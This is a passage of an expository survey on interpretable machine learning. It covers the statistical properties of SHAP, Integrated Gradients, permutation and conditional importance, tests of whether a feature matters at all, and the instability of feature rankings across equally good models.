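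Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, propose replacing the expected output with either the precision of S or its sufficiency, counted as 1 or 0 as in the earlier Shapley values on sufficiency. The table shows both, with a tolerance of less than 2 points for the interest rate:

| Value function | B's income | B's credit history | Fixed-rate contract | Other loan |
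|---|---|---|---|---|
| expected output | −11/24 | 1/24 | 0 | +1 point |
| precision | 11/24 | −1/24 | 1/2 | 0 |
| sufficiency | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Using precision corrects the interest-rate example, because the scores no longer depend on how far the other customers' rates are from 10%. It doesn't help with B, because for a model with only two possible outputs, precision is either the expected output or 1 minus it, so the scores keep their sizes and at most change sign.

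Precision has the advantage of requiring only a small change to the SHAP software. Létoffé and colleagues tested the change on six small decision trees with more than two classes. The original software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 instances, and the modified version never did. The trees came from earlier case studies of the problem, so they don't show how often the change would help elsewhere.

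With sufficiency as the value function, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. For d-DNNF circuits, calculating these new scores is NP-hard, while ordinary SHAP values take only polynomial time. The new scores also lose some information, since B's credit history now gets the same score as the postcode.

Marques-Silva and colleagues reduce the computation with nuSHAP, which draws random feature orders and treats a set as sufficient if no instance in a sample of data contradicts it. The scores are only as reliable as the sample. With many features, few sampled instances share even a handful of values with the one being explained, so a small set may count as sufficient only because the sample contains no counterexample. The FOCUS algorithm chose social security numbers because of a similar weakness.

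Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the five features ranked highest by nuSHAP and by SHAP on tabular data and images of handwritten digits, and found essentially no correlation between the two methods. The value function evidently makes a large difference in practice, but the comparison does not show which ranking is more useful.

### What a small change would do

Many people use a score to find out whether a small change in a feature would alter the output. An applicant may want to know whether earning slightly more would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark in the corner of an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues study these questions for every attribution method with two properties.

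A method is complete if it has the efficiency property. With φⱼ for the score of feature j, x for the instance and μ for the baseline distribution, this means

φ₁ + … + φ_p = f(x) − E[f(X)], where X is drawn from μ

A method is linear if it treats separate parts of a model separately. If the model is a sum f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), the score of feature j must be the score it would get in a model consisting of fⱼ alone. For such a model, the two properties together leave only one possible score:

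φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, adds up the slope of the output along a straight line from a baseline input to the instance.

Suppose a model's output depends only on income. The applicant earns 70,000, and the baseline is a person who earns nothing. The score of income is then the output at 70,000 minus the output at 0. Here are five possible models, each with straight lines between the points shown (incomes in thousands):

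| Output at 0 | Output at 60 | Output at 70 | Output at 80 | Score of income | Effect of earning slightly more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | +20 | output rises |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 40 | +20 | output falls |
| 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 | +20 | none |
| 50 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 0 | output falls |
| 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 | −40 | output rises |

A score of +20 is compatible with a rise, a fall or no effect. A score of 0 does not mean that income has no effect. The first and last models behave identically between 60,000 and 80,000, but their scores have opposite signs.

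The same construction works when the baseline is a whole population. The score is then 50 minus the average output, and changing the output for people who earn less than 60,000 or more than 80,000 can move that average to any value. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in general that any behaviour near the instance can occur with any score.

### No better than guessing

To turn this into a statement about what users can learn, Bilodeau and colleagues borrow the idea of a hypothesis test. Let F₀ be the models whose output behaves in one way near the instance, such as rising with income, and F₁ the models whose output behaves in another way, such as falling. A test h looks only at the scores and returns the probability of deciding that the model is in F₁. Its quality has two parts:

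specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h over all models in F₀

sensitivity = the lowest value of h over all models in F₁

A perfect test has a value of 1 for both. Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for both, and always choosing F₁ gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Any rule that ignores the scores has values that add up to 1. The theorem states that no test based on complete and linear scores can do better:

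specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The first two models in the table show why. One rises and the other falls, but they have the same scores, so the test must output F₁ with the same probability r for both. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − r and its sensitivity at most r.

The theorem requires the feature to vary continuously around the instance, with part of the baseline outside the range of changes under study. It also requires the possible models to include those that behave in the specified way within that range and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, can represent any piecewise linear function. The theorem does not cover the lender's rule, because a yes-or-no feature cannot change slightly.

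A test also fails under these definitions if there is even one misleading pair of models. Such pairs might be rare among the models that people actually train, but errors can be common even in simple families of models. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues consider the family f(x) = ax² − x at the point x = 1, where a varies from model to model. The output rises with x at that point when a is above 0.5. If x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6 in the baseline, the score is 0.4a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 2.5. If a follows a standard normal distribution, the sign of the score is therefore wrong for about 30% of the models.

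Linear models are an exception, because the score is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline average. Anyone who knows that difference can divide the score by it to recover the weight, unless the difference is 0. The sign of the score alone is not enough to tell whether raising the feature would raise the output. In the earlier credit-score model, 300 + 4 × income, an applicant who earned 25, which was 15 below the average, had a score of −60, although earning more would have raised the output.

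If the change is small enough, a simpler method, the gradient (the slope of the output at the instance), correctly distinguishes sensitive from insensitive models. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still be no better than guessing for such changes, because they depend on the distant baseline. For larger changes, the gradient can be wrong too.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues checked whether the problem also occurs in ordinary neural networks. They used five tabular datasets, including credit applications and the origins of wines, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 instances. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and ran the network on the altered inputs.

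One task was to tell whether increasing or decreasing the feature gave a higher output, and the test compared the score with a threshold. The other was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, and the test used only the size of the score. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method did about as well as guessing.

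The results for the direction of change may partly reflect how the test used the scores. The test did not account for whether a feature's value was above or below the baseline, so it could fail even on a linear model, where the direction can be worked out from the scores. That may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of its average. No feature can then be below the baseline, so in a linear model the sign of a nonzero score is always right. The experiments are still a fair test of the common practice of reading the direction from the sign.

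### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. Suppose the question is whether the output stays at 0 or moves by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, a movement of size ε has to show up over a stretch of about 2ε/L. A random input from the range then has a probability of about 2ε/(Lδ) of revealing it. After n runs,

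specificity = 1 and sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.1, L = 1 and δ = 1, each run has a 20% chance of revealing the movement. Ten runs give a sensitivity of 89%, and 20 runs give 99%. An insensitive model never shows a change, so false alarms don't occur.

For a yes-or-no feature, one extra run is enough, as in the earlier test for necessary features. For questions about several features at once, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, ten pixels contain a watermark and can each change by 5%. Detecting whether these changes can move the output by more than 1% takes roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%, assuming L is 1.

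## When does the evidence show that a feature matters at all?

An analyst can check whether a model's output changes when an input does by running the model again. Claims about a whole population are harder to check, because the analyst has only a sample, and even a useless feature will usually seem to help or hurt a little by chance. Statisticians therefore separate the question of whether a feature's importance is zero from the question of how large it is.

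### Five ways not to matter

Testing whether a feature's importance is zero requires a definition of zero importance. Raskutti and colleagues call such a definition a null importance and give one for each of the five senses of mattering that they distinguish. To see how they differ, suppose that 70% of applicants from the lender's district have a stable income, but only 30% of other applicants do. The lender's rule stays the same, and the credit history and the guarantor remain independent of everything else. The lender now approves 52.5% of applicants from the district and 22.5% of the others, although the rule ignores postcodes. The table shows which nulls hold for the postcode when approval is the outcome.

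| Null | The feature does not matter if | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| functional | changing it alone never changes the model's output | holds |
| marginal | knowing it alone gives no information about the outcome | fails |
| conditional | it adds no information once all the other features are known | holds |
| risk-based | the best available model predicts equally well without it | holds |
| causal | setting it to another value would not affect the outcome | holds, if moving house would not change anyone's income |

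The functional null also has local versions, which concern only small changes around one instance. If the global version holds, the feature is irrelevant in the logical sense to every prediction. The conditional null is the opposite of Kohavi and John's strong relevance.

Raskutti and colleagues point out that definitions of fairness differ in the same way. Demographic parity requires a protected attribute to be marginally null for the model's predictions, while counterfactual fairness requires it to be causally null. If the district were a protected attribute, the lender would violate demographic parity but could still satisfy counterfactual fairness.

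Some of the nulls coincide under extra assumptions. The marginal and causal nulls are equivalent if an experimenter assigns the feature's values at random. The risk-based and conditional nulls are equivalent if the available models can represent the true distribution of the outcome and the measure of error is lowest only when the whole predicted distribution is correct. Otherwise they can differ. For example, if the outcome is X² and the features are X and X², then X² adds no information once X is known, but a linear model predicts less accurately without it.

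The marginal and conditional nulls can differ even when the features are independent. If the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone gives any information about it, but the two together determine it.

### Two identical features

Suppose that X1 and X2 are always equal, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the outcome is Y = ½X1 + ½X2. Each feature is conditionally null, because it adds no information about Y once the other is known. Each is also risk-null, because a model can predict Y perfectly from the other. Neither is marginally null, because each determines Y by itself. If the formula describes the real process and someone could change one feature without changing the other, neither is causally null.

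Whether a feature is functionally null depends on which model the analyst has. In the model ½x1 + ½x2, neither feature is null, because raising either one from 0 to 2 while the other stays at 0 raises the output from 0 to 1. But the model x2 fits the data equally well, and in that model X1 is functionally null. No amount of data can show which model is right, because the two features are always equal in the data.

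The usual measures of importance divide along the same lines. Each of these compares prediction errors:

- Leave-one-out importance, also called LOCO (leave one covariate out), is the increase in error when the analyst trains a new model without the feature.
- Permutation importance keeps the model and shuffles the feature's values.
- Conditional permutation importance shuffles only the part of the feature that the other features cannot predict. The analyst predicts the feature from the others, shuffles the prediction errors and adds them back.
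- SAGE applies the Shapley formula to predictive performance. Like v(S), it has a marginal and a conditional version.

With squared error, the scores for X1 and X2 are:

| Measure | Model ½x1 + ½x2 | Model x2 |
|---|---|---|
| leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| conditional permutation | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| permutation | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 2 |
| marginal SAGE | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 1 |
| conditional SAGE | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

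The leave-one-out scores of zero are correct for X1 and X2 separately, but they do not mean that the analyst can drop both, because nothing would be left to predict Y.

### What a zero score establishes

Raskutti and colleagues distinguish the null that a method targets from the null that its zero scores identify. Leave-one-out targets the risk-based null and identifies it by definition if the analyst knows the errors of the best models exactly. Raskutti and colleagues treat permutation importance as a measure of how a given function depends on a feature, so it targets the functional null.

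The knockoff method targets the conditional null, but it selects features instead of giving each one a score with a meaningful zero. The analyst creates a decoy for each feature without looking at the outcome. Swapping any feature with its decoy must leave the joint distribution of all features and decoys unchanged. A model then scores the features and decoys together. A conditionally null feature is as likely to score below its decoy as above it, so the number of decoys that outscore their features by a given margin indicates how many null features outscore their decoys by that margin. The analyst can choose a margin that keeps the expected share of null features among those selected below a limit such as 10%. For the identical features, a valid decoy of X1 must equal X1, so the method can never select X1.

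Shapley-based methods that use predictive error target the risk-based null but do not identify it. Suppose A affects B, B affects C and C affects the outcome, with some noise at each step. A adds nothing once C is known, but it helps in the orderings where it is added before B and C, so its average contribution is above zero. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values based on causal interventions always give a null feature a score of 0, but cancellation can again give a score of 0 to a feature that is not null.

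MinShap, a recent variant, replaces the Shapley average with the smallest contribution a feature makes to any set. This gives A the right score of 0. It fails for the two coins, which both score 0 because each adds nothing until the other is known.

### Simulations with known answers

Raskutti and colleagues simulated ten kinds of data, each with six features that had a planned role and twelve that were pure noise. Where a method allowed it, they applied it to the true function instead of a fitted model. They then measured how much of the total importance each method gave to features that were null in each sense. With 500 observations and a numerical outcome, the methods differed most in four situations:

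- When each useful feature had a noisy copy that the outcome did not depend on, correlation gave the copies a lot of importance. Knockoffs gave them almost none.
- When features formed causal chains like the one from A to C, SAGE gave the most importance to the early links, which are null once the last link is known. MinShap gave them none.
- When features came in nearly identical pairs, permutation importance and Integrated Gradients gave high scores to both members. Leave-one-out gave them so little that they were hard to tell from noise.
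- When features mattered only in combination, MinShap gave 0 to all of them. Leave-one-out could have detected them in principle, but the fitted models did not learn the combinations well enough.

The labels for the nearly identical pairs are questionable. Raskutti and colleagues label one feature in each pair, a copy of the other with a little noise added, as conditionally and causally null. But the formula for the outcome uses both features, and because of the noise, neither exactly determines the other. Neither is exactly null, so a method that gives both some importance is not necessarily wrong.

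### Images and tumours

The same study compared five methods on ten images of a handwritten zero, five that a network classified most confidently and five least confidently. For the confident cases, the map of the output's slope at each pixel was almost blank. Once a network is nearly certain, small changes to the image barely move its output, so the local functional null nearly holds for every pixel. A blank map therefore doesn't show that the network ignored the image. Integrated Gradients highlighted pixels in these cases because it adds up slopes from a blank image to the actual one. MinShap's maps were clearer than SHAP's, which were diffuse, but the study had no correct map to compare them with, so the clearer maps may still be wrong.

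In the last case, Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish 362 ductal from 99 lobular breast tumours using 300 measurements of genes and proteins. They then applied twelve measures of importance, which gave conflicting results for individual molecules. Integrated Gradients gave the protein beta-catenin a high score because the predicted probability changed sharply over a small part of the protein's range, but knockoffs did not detect that it added information beyond the other measurements. Knockoffs gave a high score to one microRNA (a short RNA molecule), although the model's average output hardly changed with its level.

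MinShap gave all 300 measurements a score of 0. Many of them overlapped heavily, and the typical measurement's strongest correlation with any other was 0.72. A biologist would be wrong to conclude from the zeros that no molecule was related to tumour type, because the forest distinguished the types reasonably well, ranking a random pair of tumours of different types correctly 77% of the time.

### A condition for every measure

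Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, are less neutral about the choice of null. They propose that every measure should satisfy one condition:

importance of Xⱼ = 0 if and only if Y is independent of Xⱼ given all the other features

They call it the minimal axiom because it specifies only when a feature's importance must be zero. In their example, a house's surface area and number of rooms overlap as predictors of its price. Someone who wants to know each feature's unique contribution may want the overlap to lower both scores, while someone who cares only about useful predictors may not. The axiom permits either, provided neither feature is completely redundant.

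Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, which rules out identical features. For numerical outcomes, they also assume that the features affect only the average outcome, with independent noise added. Without that second assumption, a feature that affects only the spread of the outcome would not be conditionally null, but its importance would be 0 under a measure based on predicting the average.

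Under these assumptions, the measures divide as follows:

| Measure | Satisfies the axiom |
|---|---|
| leave-one-out | yes |
| conditional permutation | yes |
| permutation | yes |
| marginal SAGE | yes |
| conditional SAGE | no |
| leave-one-in (how well the feature predicts by itself) | no |

Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.6 and the outcome equals the first feature. The second feature explains 36% of the outcome's variance on its own but adds nothing once the first is included. Conditional SAGE averages these two contributions and gives the second feature an importance of 18%, while its leave-one-out importance is 0.

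Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that shuffling a conditionally null feature does not change the ideal predictor's output, because that predictor does not use the feature. This contradicts the common view that permutation importance can detect only marginal importance. Many researchers have thought so because shuffling a feature breaks its connection with the other features as well as with the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues classify the method as functional, which is compatible with the result because the functional and conditional nulls coincide for the ideal predictor under these assumptions.

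For squared error, leave-one-out and conditional permutation measure the same thing, apart from a factor of two. The factor arises because a feature's original and redrawn values are independent draws from the same distribution, so the difference between the resulting predictions has twice the variance of one prediction.

In simulations with 5,000 observations, only conditional SAGE and leave-one-in gave importance to an irrelevant feature. On bicycle rental data, only these two measures gave importance to the year. Reyero Lobo and colleagues conclude that the year does not matter, but their evidence comes largely from the measures they are defending. Their second experiment is more convincing because they added an artificial feature that they knew was irrelevant, and again only these two measures gave it importance.

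### When the model is not ideal

The axiom concerns the ideal predictor, and a fitted model usually gives a null feature a little weight. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, show that this can make permutation importance misleading. Suppose the outcome is x1 plus noise, x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1, and both have a variance of 1. The fitted model is 0.92x1 + 0.1x2. Their formula for the permutation importance of x2 in a very large test set gives

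2 × 0.1 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.0128

The weight on x2 partly makes up for the missing weight on x1, and shuffling x2 undoes this. More test data only makes the result more certain, so x2 will eventually count as important in a significance test. Conditional permutation gives x2 an importance of exactly 0, because the redrawn x2 still has the same relation to x1. More training data would also help, since it brings the fitted weights closer to 1 and 0.

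In simulations with 300 observations and 100 features, Chamma and colleagues found that permutation importance exceeded the intended 5% false-positive rate as correlations between features rose, while conditional permutation importance stayed within it. The two methods ranked the features almost equally well, so a measure can rank features well and still be unreliable for deciding whether a feature matters at all.

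They also predicted the ages of 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study, from brain scans and social data. Ordinary permutation found 66 brain measurements important, but conditional permutation rejected 16 of them. Nobody knows which of the 16 were truly null, but finding fewer important measurements is consistent with the simulations.

### Why zero is hard to test

An estimate of importance usually comes with a confidence interval based on the normal distribution, such as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. An interval that excludes zero does not reliably show that the feature matters, and *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) explains why. The paper defines importance as the predictive performance lost when the best possible predictor cannot use the feature. This loss can never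 be negative, because a predictor with access to the feature can ignore it, so zero is at the edge of the possible range.

In a linear model with independent features, each with a variance of 1, the leave-one-out importance of a feature is the square of its coefficient, β². Suppose the estimate b of the coefficient has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. With β = 1 and n = 100, b² is roughly normal around 1, with a standard error of about 0.2. With β = 0 and the same n, the distribution of b² is lopsided because b² cannot fall below 0, and its average is 0.01.

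The usual formula gives b² a standard error of 2|b|/√n. Dividing b² by this gives √n|b|/2, which is half the ordinary test statistic for the coefficient. A one-sided 5% test requires this ratio to exceed 1.645, so the ordinary statistic must exceed 3.29. That happens by chance only 0.1% of the time, so the test is far too strict. If a real effect gives an ordinary statistic of 2.5 on average, a test of the coefficient detects it 71% of the time and a test of its square only 21%.

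When a model has a coefficient for the feature, the analyst can test that coefficient, which can be positive or negative, and use its square only to describe the size of the effect. A neural network has no such coefficient, so the analyst has to compare the performance of two models, one with the feature and one without. If the feature is null, the two ideal predictors are the same function. The sampling errors that usually give the estimated difference in performance an approximately normal distribution then cancel, leaving only error from fitting the models, whose distribution is generally unknown. Williamson and colleagues warn that a test may then produce too many false positives or almost none, depending on how the analyst fitted the models.

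### Sample splitting

Williamson and colleagues address this by measuring the two models' performance on different people. The sampling errors then no longer cancel, so the difference in performance is approximately normal even when the importance is zero.

Testing the two models on separate applicants makes the comparison much noisier. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and a model that predicts repayment with 80% accuracy. The lender tests the model with the feature on 500 applicants and the model without it on the other 500. The difference in accuracy then has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so it has to exceed 4.2 points to be significant in a one-sided 5% test. If the feature adds 2 points, the test detects it only about one time in five. A two-sided interval would have even less power because it also allows for negative importance, which is impossible.

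*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026) compared the remedies in a simulation with 100 correlated features, a quarter of which mattered. Sample splitting had little power and needed a large sample to bring its false positives down to the intended rate.

### Wider intervals

Another remedy is to use the same people for both models but add a margin to the interval. Verdinelli and Wasserman use the outcome's standard deviation divided by √n, which is about 0.032 for a standard deviation of 1 and 1,000 observations. In that case, a feature that accounts for less than 3.2% of the outcome's variance will rarely be significant, however precise the estimate.

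Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that conditional permutation allows a smaller margin. In a linear model with normally distributed features, the average error in a null feature's score shrinks in proportion to 1/n² for conditional permutation, but only 1/n for leave-one-out. With a margin proportional to 1/n, conditional permutation had the most power in the simulation. On real breast cancer data, however, they found no important features even when they used intervals with this margin.

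### Conditional sampling

The third remedy avoids the normal approximation. The analyst keeps one model and, for each person in the test data, compares its error using the feature's real value with its error using a value redrawn to fit that person's other features. If the feature is conditionally null, the difference in error is equally likely to be positive or negative. A sign test or the Wilcoxon test, which also uses the sizes of the differences, can therefore check whether the real values give lower errors more often than chance would explain.

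If the redrawn values come from the right distribution, the false-positive rate is correct for any sample size. Otherwise, it can exceed the intended rate by at most the total variation distance (which ranges from 0 to 1) between the true distribution and the one the analyst used. If that distance is 0.03, a 5% test has a false-positive rate of at most 8%.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also prove that the estimated importance of a null feature goes to zero if the model learns to ignore it or if the redrawn values come from the right distribution. Leave-one-out lacks this protection because it relies on the errors of two separately trained models cancelling out. On the breast-cancer data, conditional sampling with the Wilcoxon test found important features while controlling false positives for an artificial null feature.

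Conditional sampling loses power when the other features nearly determine the one under study. If they predict 90% of its variance, the analyst redraws only the remaining 10%, and in a linear model the importance is a tenth of what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. Chamma and colleagues note that this follows from the definition of conditional importance, so a better test cannot fix it. They suggest testing groups of related features together. Their own test assumes an approximately normal score, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that this approximation fails for null features, whose true importance is zero. The test's good results in simulations are therefore weaker support than a proof that covers zero importance.

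Every remedy loses more power when the analyst tests many features. With 300 null features and a 5% test for each, about 15 will appear important by chance. In *xplainfi*, a paper about software for measuring importance, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) recommend that exploratory work limit the expected share of false positives among the selected features. If a single false positive would be serious, they recommend the stricter standard of limiting the chance of any. Their software does not offer tests based on SAGE's published intervals, because nobody has established how often those intervals contain the true value.

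### Significant but tiny

With enough data, almost any nonzero importance becomes statistically significant. In the linear example, a coefficient of 0.01 corresponds to an importance of 0.0001. If the noise has a variance of 1, leaving the feature out raises the squared error by 0.01%. With 10,000 observations, the ordinary test statistic averages 1, and the test usually misses the feature. The average rises to 10 with a million observations, which puts the importance above zero beyond reasonable doubt.

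A significant result from a valid test supports the claim that the feature adds some information to the others, but doesn't show that the feature is useful. Williamson and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest importance that would matter in practice, β, and testing whether the true value exceeds it. This test still requires sample splitting, because the values to rule out include zero. Claiming that a feature's importance is negligible requires an upper confidence limit below β, because a nonsignificant result may only mean that the sample was small.

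The claim that a feature matters also depends on what the analyst tested. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model, to the models a training method tends to produce, and to the best possible predictor. A significant result for one fitted model does not establish the other two kinds of importance, and none of the three shows that changing the feature would change the outcome in the world.

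Discarding every feature with a tiny importance is not always safe. In Raskutti and colleagues' simulation with pairs of nearly identical features, the outcome depends on three times the average of each pair. If the two features in a pair differ by noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, leaving out one raises the squared error by about 0.02, but leaving out both raises it by about 9.

A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose the lender changes the rule so that the postcode decides whether one applicant in 1,000 gets the loan. A model that predicts the lender's decisions without the postcode then loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

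## Can graded scores support a ranking or a share?

Applicant A's SHAP values are 11/24 for income and 1/12 each for the credit history and the guarantor. A reader could conclude that income mattered more than the credit history, that it mattered five and a half times as much, or that it accounts for 73% of the difference between A's approval and the average. The first conclusion is a ranking, which requires only an order. The second is a ratio, which also requires a meaningful zero, and for A this ratio ranges from 1 to 5.5 depending on which score is used. The third is a share, which requires a correct way to divide the whole.

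### When equally good models disagree

Even a ranking is uncertain when features are correlated. Suppose a lender trains a model on income and the debt-to-income ratio, which carry much the same information. Training usually involves some randomness, so one run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the ratio. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

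- Faithful: if a model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties. Bilodeau and colleagues used "complete" differently, for scores with the efficiency property.

The proof assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model scores j above k and another scores k above j. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say j above k, and a stable ranking keeps that order for both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put k above j, which is a contradiction.

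The assumption is realistic when two features play the same role in the data. Exchanging them in a model then gives an equally accurate model with their scores swapped.

The proof checker Lean verified this argument with no assumption beyond the Rashomon property. The Lean project contains 305 theorems, and many of the others depend on one or more of 16 added axioms. Several of these axioms describe how training behaves, such as how often a model uses each feature. Lean can show that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that they hold for real software. While writing the axioms in Lean, Caraker and colleagues found and corrected two contradictions in their original set.

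### A ratio that depends on which feature came first

The added axioms give a formula for gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting errors that the earlier trees left. Suppose two equally useful features have a correlation of ρ. The feature that the first tree happens to use absorbs most of their shared information, and the other can help only with what remains. According to the axioms, a model with T trees splits the data T/(2 − ρ²) times on the first feature and (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²) times on the other. Another axiom makes importance proportional to the number of splits, so

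ratio of importance = 1/(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.9 and 100 trees, one feature gets 84 splits and the other gets 16, a ratio of 1/0.19 = 5.26. The first feature would therefore look more than five times as important as the second, although the two are equally useful.

Caraker and colleagues also measured the ratio of splits in real boosted models, using simulated data with two groups of five correlated features:

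| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| formula | 1.10 | 5.26 |
| trees of depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 |

At high correlation, the formula gives more than twice the measured ratio for every depth. It assumes that a split captures all of a feature's information. Replacing ρ² with 0.6ρ² lowers the predicted ratio at ρ = 0.9 to 1.95, close to the measured ratio for trees of depth 1. No such correction fits the deepest trees, whose ratio exceeds 2 even at low correlation. Still, a ratio of 2 between equally useful features makes "twice as important" a misleading statement about the data. Random forests should have less of this problem, because they train their trees independently.

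### How often the order changes

To see how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. For each pair of features with a correlation stronger than 0.5, they ranked the two features by the average size of their SHAP values. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair, at least 3 of the 20 models gave the opposite order from the rest. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable.

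The survey did not measure whether the "most important feature" changed, although the paper's introduction describes this result that way. The unstable pair could be near the bottom of the list. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could change order, which helps explain why the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the others.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a lower bound, because 20 models are often too few to reveal a pair that is only slightly unstable. But chance can also make a fairly stable pair look unstable. They calculate that a pair whose order changes in only 5% of models will meet the condition 7.5% of the time. If 30 such pairs were independent, at least one would meet it about 90% of the time.

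Correlation makes a ranking unstable only if the features are also similarly important. In data on breast tumours, two measures of size with a correlation of 0.98 had a reversal rate of 48%, but another pair with a correlation of 0.82 had a rate of 2%. In data on real loans from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

The choice of model can also change the explanation of an individual decision. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of 6,602 refused applicants got a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

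### Averages, ties and partial orders

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose, called DASH, gives up completeness. The analyst trains many models independently, averages each feature's scores, and reports a tie when the averages do not clearly separate two features. To check a pair, the analyst calculates

Z = |average difference in score| / (s/√M)

where M is the number of models and s is the standard deviation of the difference between them. If Z is below 1.96, the features tie. A tie may therefore mean only that the analyst trained too few models.

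The number of models needed depends on the true average difference, Δ, and its standard deviation between models, σ. To limit the chance of getting the order wrong to 5%, the analyst needs

M ≥ 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the two measures of tumour size, Δ is only about 0.15σ, so the analyst needs about 120 models. Caraker and colleagues report that the order of this pair never reversed between averages of 50 models, although their formula predicts reversals about 14% of the time. They were probably comparing the same average with itself, because they had trained only 50 models in total.

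Averaging cannot settle the order of two features that are exactly equal. Two independent averages would rank them in opposite orders about half the time, however many models each included, so the analyst has to report a tie. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced reversals within groups from 18.7% to 3.7% while still ranking every pair. The features must therefore have differed slightly in importance in the training data, perhaps by chance, and new data could produce a different order.

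The companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), reports that DASH raised the stability of rankings from 0.34 to 0.93 on the breast-cancer data, where 1 is perfect agreement. It made little difference on Californian house prices, where rankings were already stable. A single large model with as many trees as the whole collection gave the least reproducible scores, which suggests that averaging helps because the models are independent, not because they contain more trees.

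Another option is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of features and leaves others unranked. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) studied such orders for sets of equally good models. One rule is to rank a pair only if its order is the same in every model. Suppose income scores 0.40 in nine models and 0.10 in a tenth, while debt scores 0.30 in all ten. Income averages 0.37, so averaging ranks it above debt, but the stricter rule leaves the pair unranked because the order is reversed in the tenth model. The ranking by average describes the models as a group and may not hold for each one.

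### The model in use

The impossibility does not apply if the ranking has to describe only one model. A lender with a fixed model can rank the features by that model's scores, and anyone who repeats the calculation exactly will get the same order. A refused applicant who asks what the lender's model did needs this ranking, not an average over 24 other models that played no part in the decision. The average is more useful to a scientist who wants to know what models tend to learn from the data.

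*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) requires reliable explanations to stay consistent when a model is retrained and its predictions barely change. This is reasonable if the model itself has barely changed. But two models can make nearly the same predictions from different features, and the same explanation would then be wrong about at least one of them.

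Sengupta and colleagues also require scores to be consistent when features duplicate each other, such as temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Their test deletes the duplicate's score and compares the remaining feature's score with the score it would get as the only copy. If two copies contribute 3 points each and a single copy would contribute 6, the scores fail the test even though the total is the same. Reporting the total avoids this problem. Caraker and colleagues recommend doing so for groups of correlated features, with a warning that the order within the group is unreliable.

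A ranking can be stable and still place features with no effect above the real causes of an outcome. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) simulated an outcome equal to X1 + X2 plus noise, and added three features that had no effect on it. X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.5, and every other pair of features had a correlation of 0.8. As a result, the three added features each had a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome, compared with 0.75 for X1 and X2. Random forests gave the added features the highest importance on average over 1,000 runs, so averaging over more models would not help. Fröhlich and colleagues instead reweight the training data so that the feature being scored is no longer correlated with the others. Stronger reweighting makes the scores better at identifying the real causes, but it can make the predictions less accurate.

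### Dividing an interaction

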